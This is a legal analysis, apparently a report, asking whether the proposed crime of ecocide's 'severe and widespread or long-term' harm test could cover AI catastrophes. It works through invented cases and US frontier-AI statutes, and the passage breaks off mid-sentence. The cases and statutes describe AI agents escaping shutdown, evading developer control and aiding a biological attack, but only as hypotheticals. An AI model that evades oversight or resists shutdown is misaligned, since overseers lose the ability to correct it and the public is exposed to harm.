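# Applying ecocide's "severe, widespread or long-term" harm test to AI catastrophe

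## The 2021 definition of ecocide and its test of harm

Ecocide is a proposed international crime covering acts that threaten grave damage to the environment. The American biologist Arthur Galston appears to have used the word first, at a conference on war in Washington in 1970, and lawyers have drafted versions of the crime ever since. States and campaigners now rely on the June 2021 version from the Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021). Its test of harm requires that the likely damage be severe and either widespread or long-term.

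People also use severity, spread and duration to describe the worst that AI systems might do, such as killing very many people, disrupting whole societies or permanently escaping human control. A legal test that uses these terms is therefore an obvious candidate for a crime of AI catastrophe. Whether it would fit depends on what the words cover, how the definition combines them, and how much freedom judges have in interpreting them.

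### The court and the proposal

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague is a permanent court that can try individuals for four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The International Court of Justice, in the same city, settles disputes between states. The ICC's founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC)* (1998), entered into force on 1 July 2002. The court has 125 member states, according to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026), and China, India and the United States are not among them. Rachel Killean notes in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?* that the court has power only over natural persons, not companies. An AI company could not stand trial there, though its executives could.

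The 2021 definition came from outside this system. In late 2020 the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaigning body, convened an Independent Expert Panel for the Legal Definition of Ecocide (the Panel). Philippe Sands, a London barrister and professor, and Dior Fall Sow, a former prosecutor from Senegal, chaired the Panel. Its twelve members, all lawyers, also included a former ICC judge and a former coordinator of ICC prosecutions. They met remotely five times between January and June 2021 and agreed on a text for a new Article 8 ter of the Rome Statute. Voigt, an Oslo law professor who sat on the Panel, says the aim was to start a debate about an amendment.

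The Pacific states of Vanuatu, Samoa and Fiji then submitted the text to the UN Secretary-General on 9 September 2024, as Bertram records. The version printed in the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) repeats the Panel's article word for word. Vanuatu added draft Elements of Crimes, a list of what a prosecutor would have to prove. The proposal was still formally pending on 20 November 2026, according to Global Voices' *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* (2026). The agenda that Libnanews reports for the Assembly's session of 30 November to 7 December 2026 includes no vote on it.

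Adopting the amendment would require a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, which is made up of the member states. Even then, under Article 121(5) of the Rome Statute, the court could not try ecocide committed by nationals of a member state that had not accepted the amendment, or on that state's territory.

### The definition, part by part

The definition first requires "unlawful or wanton acts". The Panel counts omissions as acts and allows several acts or omissions to be considered together. On that reading, "acts" would include a developer's failure to withdraw a dangerous model as well as the decision to release it. An act is unlawful if it breaks either national or international law. The Panel included national law because international environmental law contains few absolute prohibitions and leaves most protection to individual states. An act is wanton if the person recklessly disregards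 damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

The definition also requires the accused to have acted knowing that there was "a substantial likelihood" of the damage, a lower standard than the near certainty the ICC normally requires. Ecocide is an endangerment offence, so a person can be guilty of creating the danger even if the damage never occurs.

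The harm test is "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment", and the article defines each term. Roughly, severe damage is very serious harm, widespread damage extends beyond a limited area or affects many people, and long-term damage is irreversible or slow to heal. The environment is the earth, with its life, ice, rock, water and air, and outer space.

Put as a formula, a person commits ecocide where there is:

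**a known substantial likelihood of [damage to the environment that is severe AND (widespread OR long-term)], through acts that are (unlawful OR wanton)**

In symbols, with K for knowledge of a substantial likelihood, E for damage to the environment, S, W and L for the three harm terms, and U and N for unlawful and wanton:

K[E ∧ S ∧ (W ∨ L)] ∧ (U ∨ N)

The two either/or brackets give a prosecutor four routes to a conviction. The damage may be severe and widespread or severe and long-term, and in either case the acts may be unlawful or wanton. Every route requires both severity (S) and damage to the environment (E). An AI catastrophe therefore falls outside the crime unless the damage is to the environment, however deadly, far-reaching and permanent it might be. The knowledge requirement also covers everything inside the square brackets. Someone who foresaw severe damage but had every reason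 to think it would be brief and local did not have the required knowledge.

The Panel added the conduct requirement because it thought the harm test alone was too broad. Housing developments and transport links can do severe and lasting damage to the environment, and the Panel did not want to criminalize people who build them responsibly.

### Why severity is fixed and the other two terms are alternatives

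All three adjectives were in use before the ICC debate over ecocide. ENMOD, the 1976 treaty against hostile modification of the environment, covers effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". A year later, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions banned methods of warfare expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". Replacing "or" with "and" turned a low threshold into a very high one. The Rome Statute kept the "and" in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), which makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause such damage out of all proportion to the military advantage. This crime applies only in international armed conflict. A 1991 draft environmental crime by the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepares texts of international law, also required all three.

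The Panel describes its own rule as a mid-point. It judged ENMOD's test too low, since harm that is not severe should never count as ecocide. It considered the test in Additional Protocol I unnecessarily high, because that test would exclude acts that threaten severe and permanent damage to a small area, or severe but temporary damage across a continent. The three rules sort the possible combinations as follows.

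| Likely damage | ENMOD (any one) | 2021 definition (severe, plus one other) | Additional Protocol I and Article 8(2)(b)(iv) (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe only | passes | fails | fails |
| Widespread only | passes | fails | fails |
| Long-term only | passes | fails | fails |
| Widespread and long-term | passes | fails | fails |
| Severe and widespread | passes | passes | fails |
| Severe and long-term | passes | passes | fails |
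| Severe, widespread and long-term | passes | passes | passes |

Seven combinations pass under ENMOD, three under the 2021 definition and one under the strictest rule. Shortening the ecocide test to "severe, widespread or long-term" turns it into ENMOD's rule, which allows four combinations that the Panel excluded. The most telling is damage that is widespread and long-term but not severe. A slow, worldwide and permanent change that hurt nobody very badly would not be ecocide, and a parallel AI case, such as a lasting but mild dependence on automated systems, would fail the test for the same reason.

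The table compares only how each text joins the terms. The texts also differ in how much harm each term requires. The background materials to Additional Protocol I set larger areas and longer periods than the official interpretation of ENMOD did.

Not everyone accepts that the Panel found the right place between the two. Killean reports that the legal scholar Tara Smith thinks the all-three rule is too demanding to protect the environment in war but possibly right for ecocide, while one of the Panel's own members thinks it suits military attacks but is too demanding for ecocide. Smith's view has some merit, because a crime that applies in peacetime reaches ordinary business and needs some way of picking out the gravest cases. But the Panel's definition also requires unlawful or wanton conduct, so the harm test does not have to pick out those cases alone.

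Global Voices reports that previous attempts to prosecute environmental destruction at the ICC have failed, and analysts at the Conflict and Environment Observatory still find the older war-crime standard ambiguous. The three adjectives would be familiar to judges in an ecocide case, but there is very little case law on what they mean.

### How far judges may stretch the words

With so little precedent, the rules of interpretation matter a great deal. The ICC has an unusual rule in Article 22(2) of the Rome Statute, which is reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Nullum crimen sine lege*. Each crime's definition "shall be strictly construed", and judges may not extend it to conduct that is merely similar. If the definition is ambiguous, they must read it "in favour of the person being investigated, prosecuted or convicted".

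Strict construction means that when a word has a narrow and a broad meaning and both are reasonable, a judge takes the narrow one. Article 22(2) also forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy. Suppose a prosecutor argued that wrecking a payment network should count as wrecking a river, because a modern society depends on the network much as a farming valley depends on its river. Even if the comparison is a good one, a conviction could not rest on it. The prosecutor would have to show that the network, or whatever its failure damaged, falls within Article 8 ter's definition of "environment".

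Article 22(1) also limits criminal responsibility under the Statute to conduct that was already a crime within the court's jurisdiction when it took place. If states waited for an AI catastrophe before defining a crime to cover it, the court could not apply the new crime to the people who had caused that catastrophe.

The practical weight of strict construction is less certain than the rule's wording suggests. William Schabas, in *Strict Construction and the Rome Statute*, finds that judges have seldom cited the rule and have applied it even less often. They rely far more often on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose general rules let a reader consider a treaty's purpose. Two ICC judges have disagreed about which takes precedence. Judge Van den Wyngaert wrote in the *Ngudjolo* case in 2012 that Article 22(2) overrides the ordinary methods of reading treaties, especially reading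 by purpose. Judge Eboe-Osuji wrote in the *Ruto* case in 2016 that it has no such precedence and applies only when the other methods have failed to remove a doubt. Both judges were writing separate opinions, which did not settle the matter for the court.

The difference between the two views matters more for ambiguity than for analogy. The sentence that favours the accused applies only "in case of ambiguity", a condition that the sentence against analogy lacks. This leaves room to argue that purpose may resolve the ambiguity first.

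In 2009 a pre-trial chamber in the *Bemba* case relied on the rule in holding that the Statute's default mental element does not extend to recklessness. The Panel wanted a standard close to recklessness for ecocide, so it wrote one into the definition rather than leaving judges to supply it.

Schabas sees the history of the rule of strict construction as a further reason to take it seriously. A 1994 draft statute had no such rule, and the phrase "strictly construed" appeared in a footnote in April 1998, a few months before states adopted the treaty. He reads it as a response to the judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal, who had extended the law of war crimes to civil wars and developed a new theory of joint liability. He suspects that many of the drafters cared more about protecting states than about protecting defendants. If he is right, a chamber that expanded an environmental crime to cover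 AI would be doing almost exactly what the drafters meant to prevent.

The form of the 2021 definition partly favours a broader reading. Article 7 of the Rome Statute defines crimes against humanity through a list of acts, such as enslavement, whereas the Panel chose a general formula. Killean credits this choice with leaving room for kinds of destruction that nobody foresaw, but warns that it places a heavy burden of interpretation on prosecutors and courts. She would prefer a general definition with examples and a residual category. The definition names no industry or technology, so releasing an AI model can be an "act" as readily as opening a mine. But it has a closed definition of what the act must endanger, and strict construction limits interpretation most there. That rule binds only judges, so states remain free to write a different protected object into the crime.

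### Three invented cases

Neither the Panel's commentary nor Vanuatu's proposal mentions AI, so any conclusion about how the definition applies to an AI catastrophe is an inference from the text. This report uses three hypothetical cases so that the inference starts from fixed facts.

In the *pathogen case*, a developer releases an AI model that gives a small group decisive help with a biological attack. The attack kills 40,000 people in one city but affects no other species and leaves the surrounding ecosystem unharmed.

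In the *outage case*, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) halt payments, electricity and hospital records in several states for three weeks, after which everything is restored. Because the damage doesn't last, the case could meet the 2021 harm test only as severe and widespread damage. Its short duration alone would make it fail under Additional Protocol I, which requires damage to be severe, widespread and long-term.

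In the *runaway-agents case*, AI agents are running on servers in many countries and nobody can shut them down. AI researchers call this loss of control, meaning that the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very hard or impossible. With no deaths or wreckage to point to yet, a prosecutor would have to base the charge on what the agents were likely to do next.

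## Whether harm to people counts as damage to the environment

None of the three invented cases harms a forest, a river or the air. People die in the pathogen case, services stop in the outage case, and in the runaway-agents case the only problem so far is that nobody can shut the agents down. All three harm terms in the 2021 definition describe damage to the environment, so a court would have to decide whether harm to people can count as such damage before asking how severe, widespread or long-term these harms are.

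### What the Panel meant by "environment"

Article 8 ter defines the environment with a list made up of the earth, its five spheres (biosphere, cryosphere, lithosphere, hydrosphere and atmosphere) and outer space. The Stop Ecocide Foundation's commentary takes the five spheres from Earth system science. The lithosphere is the planet's interior and surface, the hydrosphere is its water, the cryosphere is its ice, and the atmosphere is the gas around it. The biosphere is "that part of the planet that can support living things".

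The Panel could have left "environment" undefined, as the International Law Commission did in its work on protecting the environment in armed conflict. The term's meaning could then have changed as people came to understand the environment better. But the Panel thought that criminal law may need more clarity than environmental law in general, so it defined the term with a fixed list. A prosecutor who wanted to add electricity grids or payment systems would be asking judges for flexibility that the Panel had considered and decided against.

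"The earth", the first item on the list, is better read as the planet as a natural system, with the five spheres describing what that system includes. If it meant everything on the planet, it would cover power stations, servers and people, but there would then be no point in naming the planet's ice and water as well.

The definition of "severe" refers to human life. Severe damage involves "very serious adverse changes, disruption or harm to any element of the environment", and the Panel added the clause "including grave impacts on human life or natural, cultural or economic resources". Whether an AI catastrophe can be ecocide without damaging nature depends largely on how that clause connects to the words before it.

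### Three readings of the human-life clause

On the *consequence reading*, harm to people counts only when damage to the environment causes it. If mine waste poisons a river and kills villagers downstream, their deaths help to show how severe the damage to the river was. An earlier definition by Polly Higgins, the British lawyer whose work prepared the way for the Panel, had a similar structure. *Stop Ecocide International's Blueprint for Ecocide Is Compromised by Anthropocentrism* (Winter, 2023) quotes this definition, which required damage to ecosystems so extensive that it severely diminished the inhabitants' "peaceful enjoyment" of their territory.

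On the *biosphere reading*, people are part of the biosphere because they are living things, so killing them in large numbers is itself damage to the environment, even if nothing else in the environment is harmed.

On the *stand-alone reading*, a grave impact on human life or economic resources is severe damage even if no element of nature is harmed.

The grammar counts most against the stand-alone reading. "Including" introduces examples of something already mentioned, which here is harm to an element of the environment. To make the clause independent, a judge would have to replace "including" with "or". Even that would not be enough, because the article's first paragraph requires damage to the environment, and the definition of "severe" only describes how serious that damage must be. Winter, who dislikes the clause, also treats it as only an indicative list.

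The best support for the stand-alone reading comes from the clause's history. The Committee on Disarmament interpreted "severe" in ENMOD as serious or significant harm to "human life, natural and economic resources or other assets", without mentioning the environment. The Panel called that threshold sufficient for ecocide, which suggests that it wanted harm to human life to be enough. But ENMOD covers only harm caused by the hostile manipulation of natural processes. The crime of ecocide has no such limit, and when the Panel adapted the formula for it, the Panel added "any element of the environment" before the human-life clause.

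The word "including" gives stronger support to the biosphere reading. If grave impacts on human life are among the harms to elements of the environment, human life seems to be one of those elements. The definition of "widespread" also supports this reading. It covers damage suffered by an ecosystem, a species or a large number of human beings, and ecosystems and species suffer damage as parts of the environment. In *‘Human, all too human’*, Gillett (2025), who prosecuted international cases in The Hague for over a decade, also takes the Panel's "biosphere" to include humans. He concludes that severe and widespread harm to people would in theory be ecocide even if they lived in a major city, which he presents as a danger in the drafting.

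However, the inference from "including" would count too many things as elements of the environment, because the same clause lists cultural and economic resources. If being listed made something an element of the environment, a bank's reserves would be one too. The Panel explained that it added "cultural" to bring out the cultural value of elements of the environment, particularly to indigenous peoples. On that explanation, the clause describes nature's value to people. They may hold a forest sacred or make a living from a fishery, and they may depend on either to survive.

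The Panel's note on the biosphere does not settle whether harm to people counts. If the biosphere is the part of the planet that can support life, people live in it but are not part of it. But that literal reading would also exclude animals and plants, and the Panel clearly wanted damage to a whole species to count. A judge would probably read "biosphere" to include wild organisms and would then need a reason to exclude humans.

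There are reasons to count harm to people as damage to the environment. In ordinary use, an environment is what surrounds someone. The Panel traces "ecocide" to *oikos*, the Greek for a house or home. Its proposed addition to the Rome Statute's preamble describes the destruction of the environment as "gravely endangering natural and human systems worldwide".

The biosphere reading would also extend ecocide to almost any mass killing, with or without ecological damage, which few supporters of an ecocide law would welcome. A militia that shot several thousand people in a city would commit ecocide, because the killings would be unlawful and the harm would be severe and affect a large number of people. ICC Forum's *Background Materials* describe ecocide as the only crime in the Statute that would not require human harm. Christopher Lentz, who contributed to the same ICC Forum debate as Killean,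 sees it as an ecocentric crime that would complement the human-centred ones. Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with treating massacres as environmental offences, though neither strictly rules out the biosphere reading, since a crime that does not require human harm could still treat it as sufficient.

The Panel's remark about a single city fits the consequence reading best. The Panel rejected a test based on hundreds or thousands of square kilometres because that might exclude "acts of environmental damage that harm thousands of people in a single city". Here the harm to people results from environmental damage, so the description would cover poison gas escaping from a factory but not a shooting. The remark concerns the meaning of "widespread", so it shows that a small area can be enough but does not change the meaning of "environment".

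Strict construction also favours the consequence reading. The biosphere reading is possible, but a judge applying this rule should choose the consequence reading because it is narrower and at least as reasonable. The stand-alone reading is ruled out before the rule applies, because the text would have to be changed to support it.

### What each reading does to AI disasters

The table applies the readings to the three invented cases, with the pathogen case split in two, and to two disasters whose harm passes through nature. It shows only whether there would be damage to the environment, not whether the crime's other elements are met.

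| Disaster | Consequence reading | Biosphere reading | Stand-alone reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen that passes only from person to person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pathogen that lingers in a city's soil or water | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Outage | No | Only if people die or fall ill | Yes, through economic resources |
| Runaway agents | Only if they are likely to damage nature | Only if they are likely to kill or injure people | Only if they are likely to harm lives or resources |
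| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organism that spreads through ecosystems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A released pathogen might itself be an adverse change to the environment. If someone put a chemical into a reservoir and it poisoned people but no other species, most people would say that the water had been damaged. Anthrax spores, which can survive in soil for decades, could contaminate a city's ground in much the same way. The Panel's definition does not require the adverse change to harm wildlife, and the human-life clause suggests that a court may measure the change by its effect on people. A prosecutor could therefore argue, even on the consequence reading, that the contaminated ground was the damage to the environment and that the 40,000 deaths showed how severe it was.

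The argument is much weaker for a virus that people catch from each other. Such a virus stays in the air only briefly, so the only lasting change is in human bodies. The prosecutor could cite the Panel's note and argue that a city with a lethal epidemic is a part of the planet less able to support living things. But armed gangs can also make a city less able to support living things, and nobody would call them environmental damage. The original case, in which the surrounding ecosystem is unharmed, includes no detail about how the pathogen spreads. On the consequence reading, that detail could determine whether a court could treat the attack as damage to the environment.

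There is no comparable argument in the outage case, because switching off data centres and power lines does not alter the lithosphere they stand on. If the agents also stopped the pumps at sewage works and untreated waste killed a river, that would be damage to the environment, and illness from the dirty water would count towards its severity. Deaths in hospitals that had lost their records would still not count, because the damage to the river would not have caused them.

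In the runaway-agents case, losing human control over AI would not itself count as damage on any of the three readings, even the stand-alone reading, which is the broadest. Human control is neither a human life nor a natural, cultural or economic resource in any ordinary sense. A prosecutor would have to point to damage that the agents were likely to cause.

Some AI disasters would damage the natural environment, so the environmental requirement would be no obstacle to prosecuting them. If an AI system gave a false warning of attack and a state responded with nuclear weapons, fires and fallout would damage air, soil and water. Part of the Panel's proposed preamble comes from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which describes the environment as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings". An AI-designed fungus that destroyed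 crops and their wild relatives would damage the biosphere on any reading, whether or not a famine followed.

Industrial accidents belong in the same group. Gillett reports that the scholar Tsilonis lists the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the 2023 destruction of the Kakhovka Dam as "infamous ecocides". AI agents in charge of a reactor or a dam could cause similar disasters, and the environmental damage would be the same as if a human operator had caused them.

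The consequence reading therefore separates AI disasters by how the harm reaches people. If two equally reckless attacks killed the same number of people, one by poisoning a reservoir and the other by disabling ambulances, only the first could be ecocide. This distinction is much less arbitrary in a crime designed to protect the environment than it seems to someone concerned mainly with the deaths.

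### The dispute over human-centred drafting

Scholars of ecocide disagree about how much the definition should say about people. They distinguish *anthropocentric* approaches, which put human interests first, from *ecocentric* ones, which value nature for its own sake. Their debate is about rivers and forests, so any implications for AI have to be inferred.

Winter, a lecturer in international law at Newcastle University, thinks the Panel's text is anthropocentric almost throughout. He objects to the human-life clause because a "resource" ordinarily means something useful to people, and he would have preferred examples that did not mention people, or no examples. He attributes the result to the Panel's weak position, since it was working under a campaigning body and wrote what it thought states might accept. He tentatively suggests that the International Law Commission should draft the crime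 instead.

Part of this criticism goes further than the text supports. Winter claims that damage will generally be ecocide only if it harms people in some way, yet he concedes that damage to parts of nature with no human use could still qualify. His approach would remove the human-life clause, and in the AI case both the biosphere reading and the stand-alone reading would then lose their main support in the text. Deaths from a poisoned river would no longer be an explicit example of severe damage.

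In *Criminalizing Ecocide*, Hamilton, a law professor at American University, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the Panel treats humans as separate from nature. Her concern is the cost-benefit test for "wanton" acts. If a company dams a river, the test weighs the damage to the river against the benefit of the new reservoir. In her view, this leaves out the people who depended on the river's fish and the Indigenous communities that looked to the river for guidance. She would weigh the harm to both nature and people against the benefits to people.

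The consequence reading partly addresses her point. If grave impacts on human life help make environmental damage severe, a court can already count the people the dam harms when it decides whether the damage is excessive.

Hamilton's principle that humans are inseparable from nature gives the biosphere reading less support than it seems to, because her examples mostly show that people depend on nature. People need clean air, drinking water and stable weather, so damage to nature eventually harms them, but it does not follow that harm to people damages nature. Gillett makes this objection to her in general terms when he writes that humans rely on natural resources to survive but nature does not rely on humans to thrive. In the pathogen case, for example, 40,000 people die and the ecosystem around them is unharmed.

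Gillett wants the crime of ecocide to protect the environment whether or not anyone is hurt. He fears that if the law puts people and nature in one category, people will come to dominate it because, unlike rivers, they can speak for themselves. Several international crimes already protect people, including genocide, persecution and forcible displacement, but only one, the war crime in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), was designed to protect the environment. His own definition of ecocide lists prohibited acts, and harm to humans is not among them. Using the present definition against an AI outage would be an extreme case of what he warns about, because it would apply the environmental movement's wording to something other than environmental harm.

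Killean likewise values a separate crime because it would recognise environmental destruction as a harm in its own right. She worries, however, that the ICC can award reparations only to natural and legal persons, which excludes animal species, forests and waterways, and she thinks this keeps ecocide tied to a human-centred view. The Asser Institute's *New publication ecocide the environment as victim at the International Criminal Court* (2023) summarises a contrary argument by Giovanna Frisso of the University of Lincoln that the Rome Statute's framework already allows nonhuman victims.

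The court's rules on victims determine who can receive reparations for a crime within its jurisdiction, but they cannot make something a crime. The bereaved families in the pathogen case are the kind of victims the court recognises, but citing them would not prove that ecocide protects people. They would be victims of ecocide only if the deaths resulted from damage to the environment.

### The argument against stretching the definition

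The case for keeping AI harms that bypass nature outside the 2021 definition has four premises:

1. Ecocide requires damage to the environment.
2. The environment, as the article defines it, does not include people, their institutions or their machines.
3. If the definition is ambiguous, a court must take the meaning that favours the accused.
4. A gap in the law does not entitle judges to widen a crime.

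If all four are true, harm that bypasses nature cannot be ecocide, however many people it kills.

Nobody disputes that the article's first paragraph requires damage to the environment. The Panel's definition of "severe" cannot meet that requirement, because it separates grave damage from slight damage and so applies only where there is already damage to the environment. The best opposing argument is that the definition's human-life clause shows what kind of damage the first paragraph covers, but this reads too much into the clause.

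The claim that people are outside the environment is the least secure of the four. Gillett opposes including people but thinks the word "biosphere" already includes them, and a judge who counted every other species would have some trouble explaining why humans were an exception. The strongest argument for excluding people is the militia example, because a definition of the environment that makes mass shootings ecocide is probably wrong. That argument does not help the accused in a case of contaminated soil or water, where the prosecutor does not need to argue that people are part of the biosphere. Even if a court accepted the biosphere reading, it would not cover machines and institutions, such as payment systems, because they are not alive.

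Against the rule on ambiguity, a prosecutor could cite Judge Eboe-Osuji's view that a court should first use the treaty's purpose to remove the doubt. The proposed preamble mentions human systems, and the 1996 opinion behind it connects the environment with human health and with "generations unborn". This is a fair reply, but it extends the environment only a little beyond nature. The 1996 opinion supports protecting people's surroundings because their lives and health depend on them. A judge who reasoned from that purpose might well include a city's contaminated soil, but the purpose gives no reason to include a payment network. It therefore makes little difference to the outage case which judge was right about Article 22(2).

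The most serious challenge to the last premise comes from the court's own practice. Killean observes that international courts have been flexible about the limits of written law when the conduct is universally abhorrent, as with forced marriage. Helping to kill 40,000 people with a pathogen is also universally abhorrent. But she adds that such flexibility is difficult in environmental cases, where clear prohibitions are often missing.

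Crimes against humanity also have an open category, "other inhumane acts", which judges can apply to conduct the drafters did not name. According to Gillett, the appeal judges in *Ongwen* upheld this category as sufficiently precise. The 2021 definition has no equivalent. Its list of what counts as the environment ends with outer space and has no catch-all such as "or anything of similar importance".

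## "Severe" harm and mass deaths

Even if a court accepted the biosphere reading and treated human deaths as environmental damage in their own right, the prosecutor in the pathogen case would still have to prove that the damage was severe. With 40,000 people dead, this would be easy. But Article 8 ter doesn't specify a number, and a court would find little in the text to help it decide whether 400 deaths, or 40, were enough.

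### Where the wording comes from

The Panel adapted its definition of "severe" from the official interpretation of ENMOD by the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. The Stop Ecocide Foundation quotes the earlier definition in its commentary, and it differs from the Panel's in several places.

| | Committee on Disarmament, on ENMOD | 2021 definition |
|---|---|---|
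| How bad | Serious or significant | Very serious; "grave" for impacts on human life and resources |
| Kind of effect | Disruption or harm | Adverse changes, disruption or harm |
| What it affects | Human life, natural and economic resources, or other assets | Any element of the environment, including impacts on human life and on natural, cultural or economic resources |

When the Panel replaced "other assets" with "cultural", it removed a residual category. A prosecutor could have used "other assets" to cover hospital records or a power station without having to show that they were economic resources.

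Under the ENMOD interpretation, "significant" harm is enough, and in law "significant" often means little more than noticeable. In its commentary, the Panel called this threshold sufficient for ecocide, but it wrote "very serious" into the article and did not explain why it raised the standard. A prosecutor could quote the commentary in support of the lower standard and add that several countries' military manuals use the ENMOD wording for environmental harm. The defence would quote the article and should win, because the commentary is not part of the proposed law and strict construction favours the narrower meaning.

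Neither version of "severe" includes a measurement. The Committee on Disarmament gave rough figures only for "widespread" (several hundred square kilometres) and "long-lasting" (several months or a season), and the Panel removed both.

Van den Heede, in *Ecocide as the Fifth Core Crime in the Rome Statute*, is unsure whether older readings of the three terms would carry over to ecocide. He points out that lawyers read the terms narrowly in Additional Protocol I partly because damage must satisfy all three, whereas ecocide requires only two and applies in peacetime. His doubt matters less for severity than for the other terms, since both texts require severity.

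### How many deaths are enough

Severity could mean how badly each victim suffers, or how much harm there is in total. The article's definition of "widespread" gives some support to the first meaning, because it already covers damage suffered by "a large number of human beings". If severity also depended on the number of victims, the number of deaths in a mass killing would satisfy both requirements, and the severity requirement would add nothing.

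But if deaths count as environmental damage, an ordinary murder would pass a harm test based only on each victim's suffering. One death would be severe, because death is about the worst thing that can happen to a person, and long-term, because it is irreversible. No court would accept that a murder meets the harm test for ecocide, so severity has to depend at least partly on how many people die. The article doesn't give a number, so judges would have to work it out.

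They would have two clues. Killean recalls that international criminal law is meant for crimes that "deeply shock the conscience of humanity", which suggests a high threshold. In its remark about a single city, the Panel also called damage that harms thousands of people "particularly egregious". Though that remark concerns "widespread", it shows the scale of harm the Panel considered a clear case.

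On that evidence, 40,000 deaths would be severe and 4,000 probably would be too. A court would probably leave 40 deaths to national law. The difficult cases would involve a few hundred deaths, where the rule that ambiguity favours the accused would raise the threshold. This is a guess at how judges would reason, since the crime does not exist.

The death toll alone is also a poor guide to severity. A pathogen that killed 400 people in a city of ten million would kill 0.004 per cent of the population, while the same number of deaths on an island of 1,000 people would destroy a community. A judge could reasonably call only the island deaths a grave impact on human life.

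The text is less clear about injuries. Suppose the pathogen blinded 40,000 people and killed nobody. "Human life" might mean people's survival or the way they live, and strict construction favours the first meaning. The prosecutor could still rely on the words "harm to any element of the environment". The human-life clause only gives examples of such harm, and people are one of the elements on the biosphere reading.

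Ecocide is an endangerment offence, so a court would have to assess the damage that was likely when the developer released the model. The number of people who eventually died would be evidence of that damage, but it could still have been severe if the police had stopped the attackers at the laboratory. If everyone involved had good reason to expect a dozen deaths, a freak chain of events that killed 40,000 would not make the earlier danger severe.

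### The vagueness objection

Critics of the 2021 definition think it is too vague for a crime. ICC Forum's *Why the IEP's Draft Definition of Ecocide Cannot Work as a Core Crime*, a comment in the debate to which Killean contributed, argues that the definition gives no way to measure "very serious" harm, although the Panel could have referred to the number of species lost, the quantity of greenhouse gases or the share of a population displaced. The phrase "any element of the environment" adds to the problem because it covers everything from microbes to outer space, and no common scale exists for comparing harm to such different things.

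The comment's main example is Nam Theun 2, a hydroelectric dam in Laos dating from 2010. Its capacity of 1,070 megawatts was 42 per cent of the country's total at the time. Supporters credited the dam with reducing poverty, giving resettled villagers modern housing and protecting local wildlife. According to the comment, these claims are overstated. The project displaced more than 6,000 indigenous people, flooded forests, reduced aquatic life and damaged water quality.

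Whether this damage was severe depends on what a court looks at. One judge might concentrate on the fish stocks, another on the changes to the river and a third on the loss of ancestral land, and the definition does not rank them. The same difficulty affects the other terms:

- For "wanton", a court would have to weigh the damage against the benefits, but the government, investors and displaced villagers would each value the electricity differently.
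- For "widespread", damage of a given size might count in a small island state but not in a large country.
- For "long-term", fish migration might recover in years and the forest in decades, and the definition does not tell a court which recovery to measure.

According to the comment, planners could not tell in advance whether a project like this was criminal, so the law would give them neither fair warning nor a clear reason to change their plans. Prosecutors would have wide discretion at a court that critics already accuse of bias because most of its defendants have been African. The court has issued only eleven convictions in two decades and would have to spend scarce resources on expert disputes about the thresholds. Several countries, including Armenia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, have similarly vague ecocide laws. The comment found no reported convictions under any of them, though governments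 may have had other reasons not to prosecute.

Besides its concern about harm confined to one city, the Panel thought a fixed area would make no sense for climate systems, which have no definable area. It rejected fixed periods as arbitrary, because a few months would probably be too short and several decades possibly too long. It gave no separate reason for leaving severity without a number, but the same reasoning applies, since any figure would exclude some disasters as bad as those it included. The comment emphasises a political motive for the open wording, that states were more likely to accept familiar language.

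The objection is strong for dams and much weaker for mass deaths. Nam Theun 2 is a hard case because it caused several kinds of harm that are difficult to compare and also supplied a poor country with electricity. The pathogen case involves only deaths, which can be counted, and the only doubt is how many count as severe. No developer could plausibly claim to have had no warning that 40,000 deaths would be "very serious".

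Both the comment and Van den Heede doubt that judges trained in criminal law can assess complex ecological evidence. This is also less of a concern with mass deaths, because criminal judges are used to cases about deaths, although they would need epidemiologists to tell them which deaths the attack had caused.

The objection about uneven enforcement is harder to dismiss. According to the comment, prosecutors are likely to concentrate on poorer countries while companies based in richer ones escape attention. Many leading AI developers are American companies, and the United States is not a member of the court. A more precise definition of severity would not make enforcement more even.

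### The figures in American AI laws

Some American states have taken the opposite approach and defined an AI catastrophe with numbers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's database of AI laws has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) to use the same definition. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions "virtually identical" and reports that the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

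All three laws concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will contribute to harm above a set amount.

| Law | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage to or loss of property | Required link to the model | Main duties |
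|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Material contribution to harm from a single incident involving one of three model behaviours | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Same | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
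| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Same | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours; safety framework and yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The three behaviours are giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the developer or user. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists these alongside the casualty figure as if any one of the four were enough. The enacted text combines them. Written in the same way as the ecocide formula, it requires:

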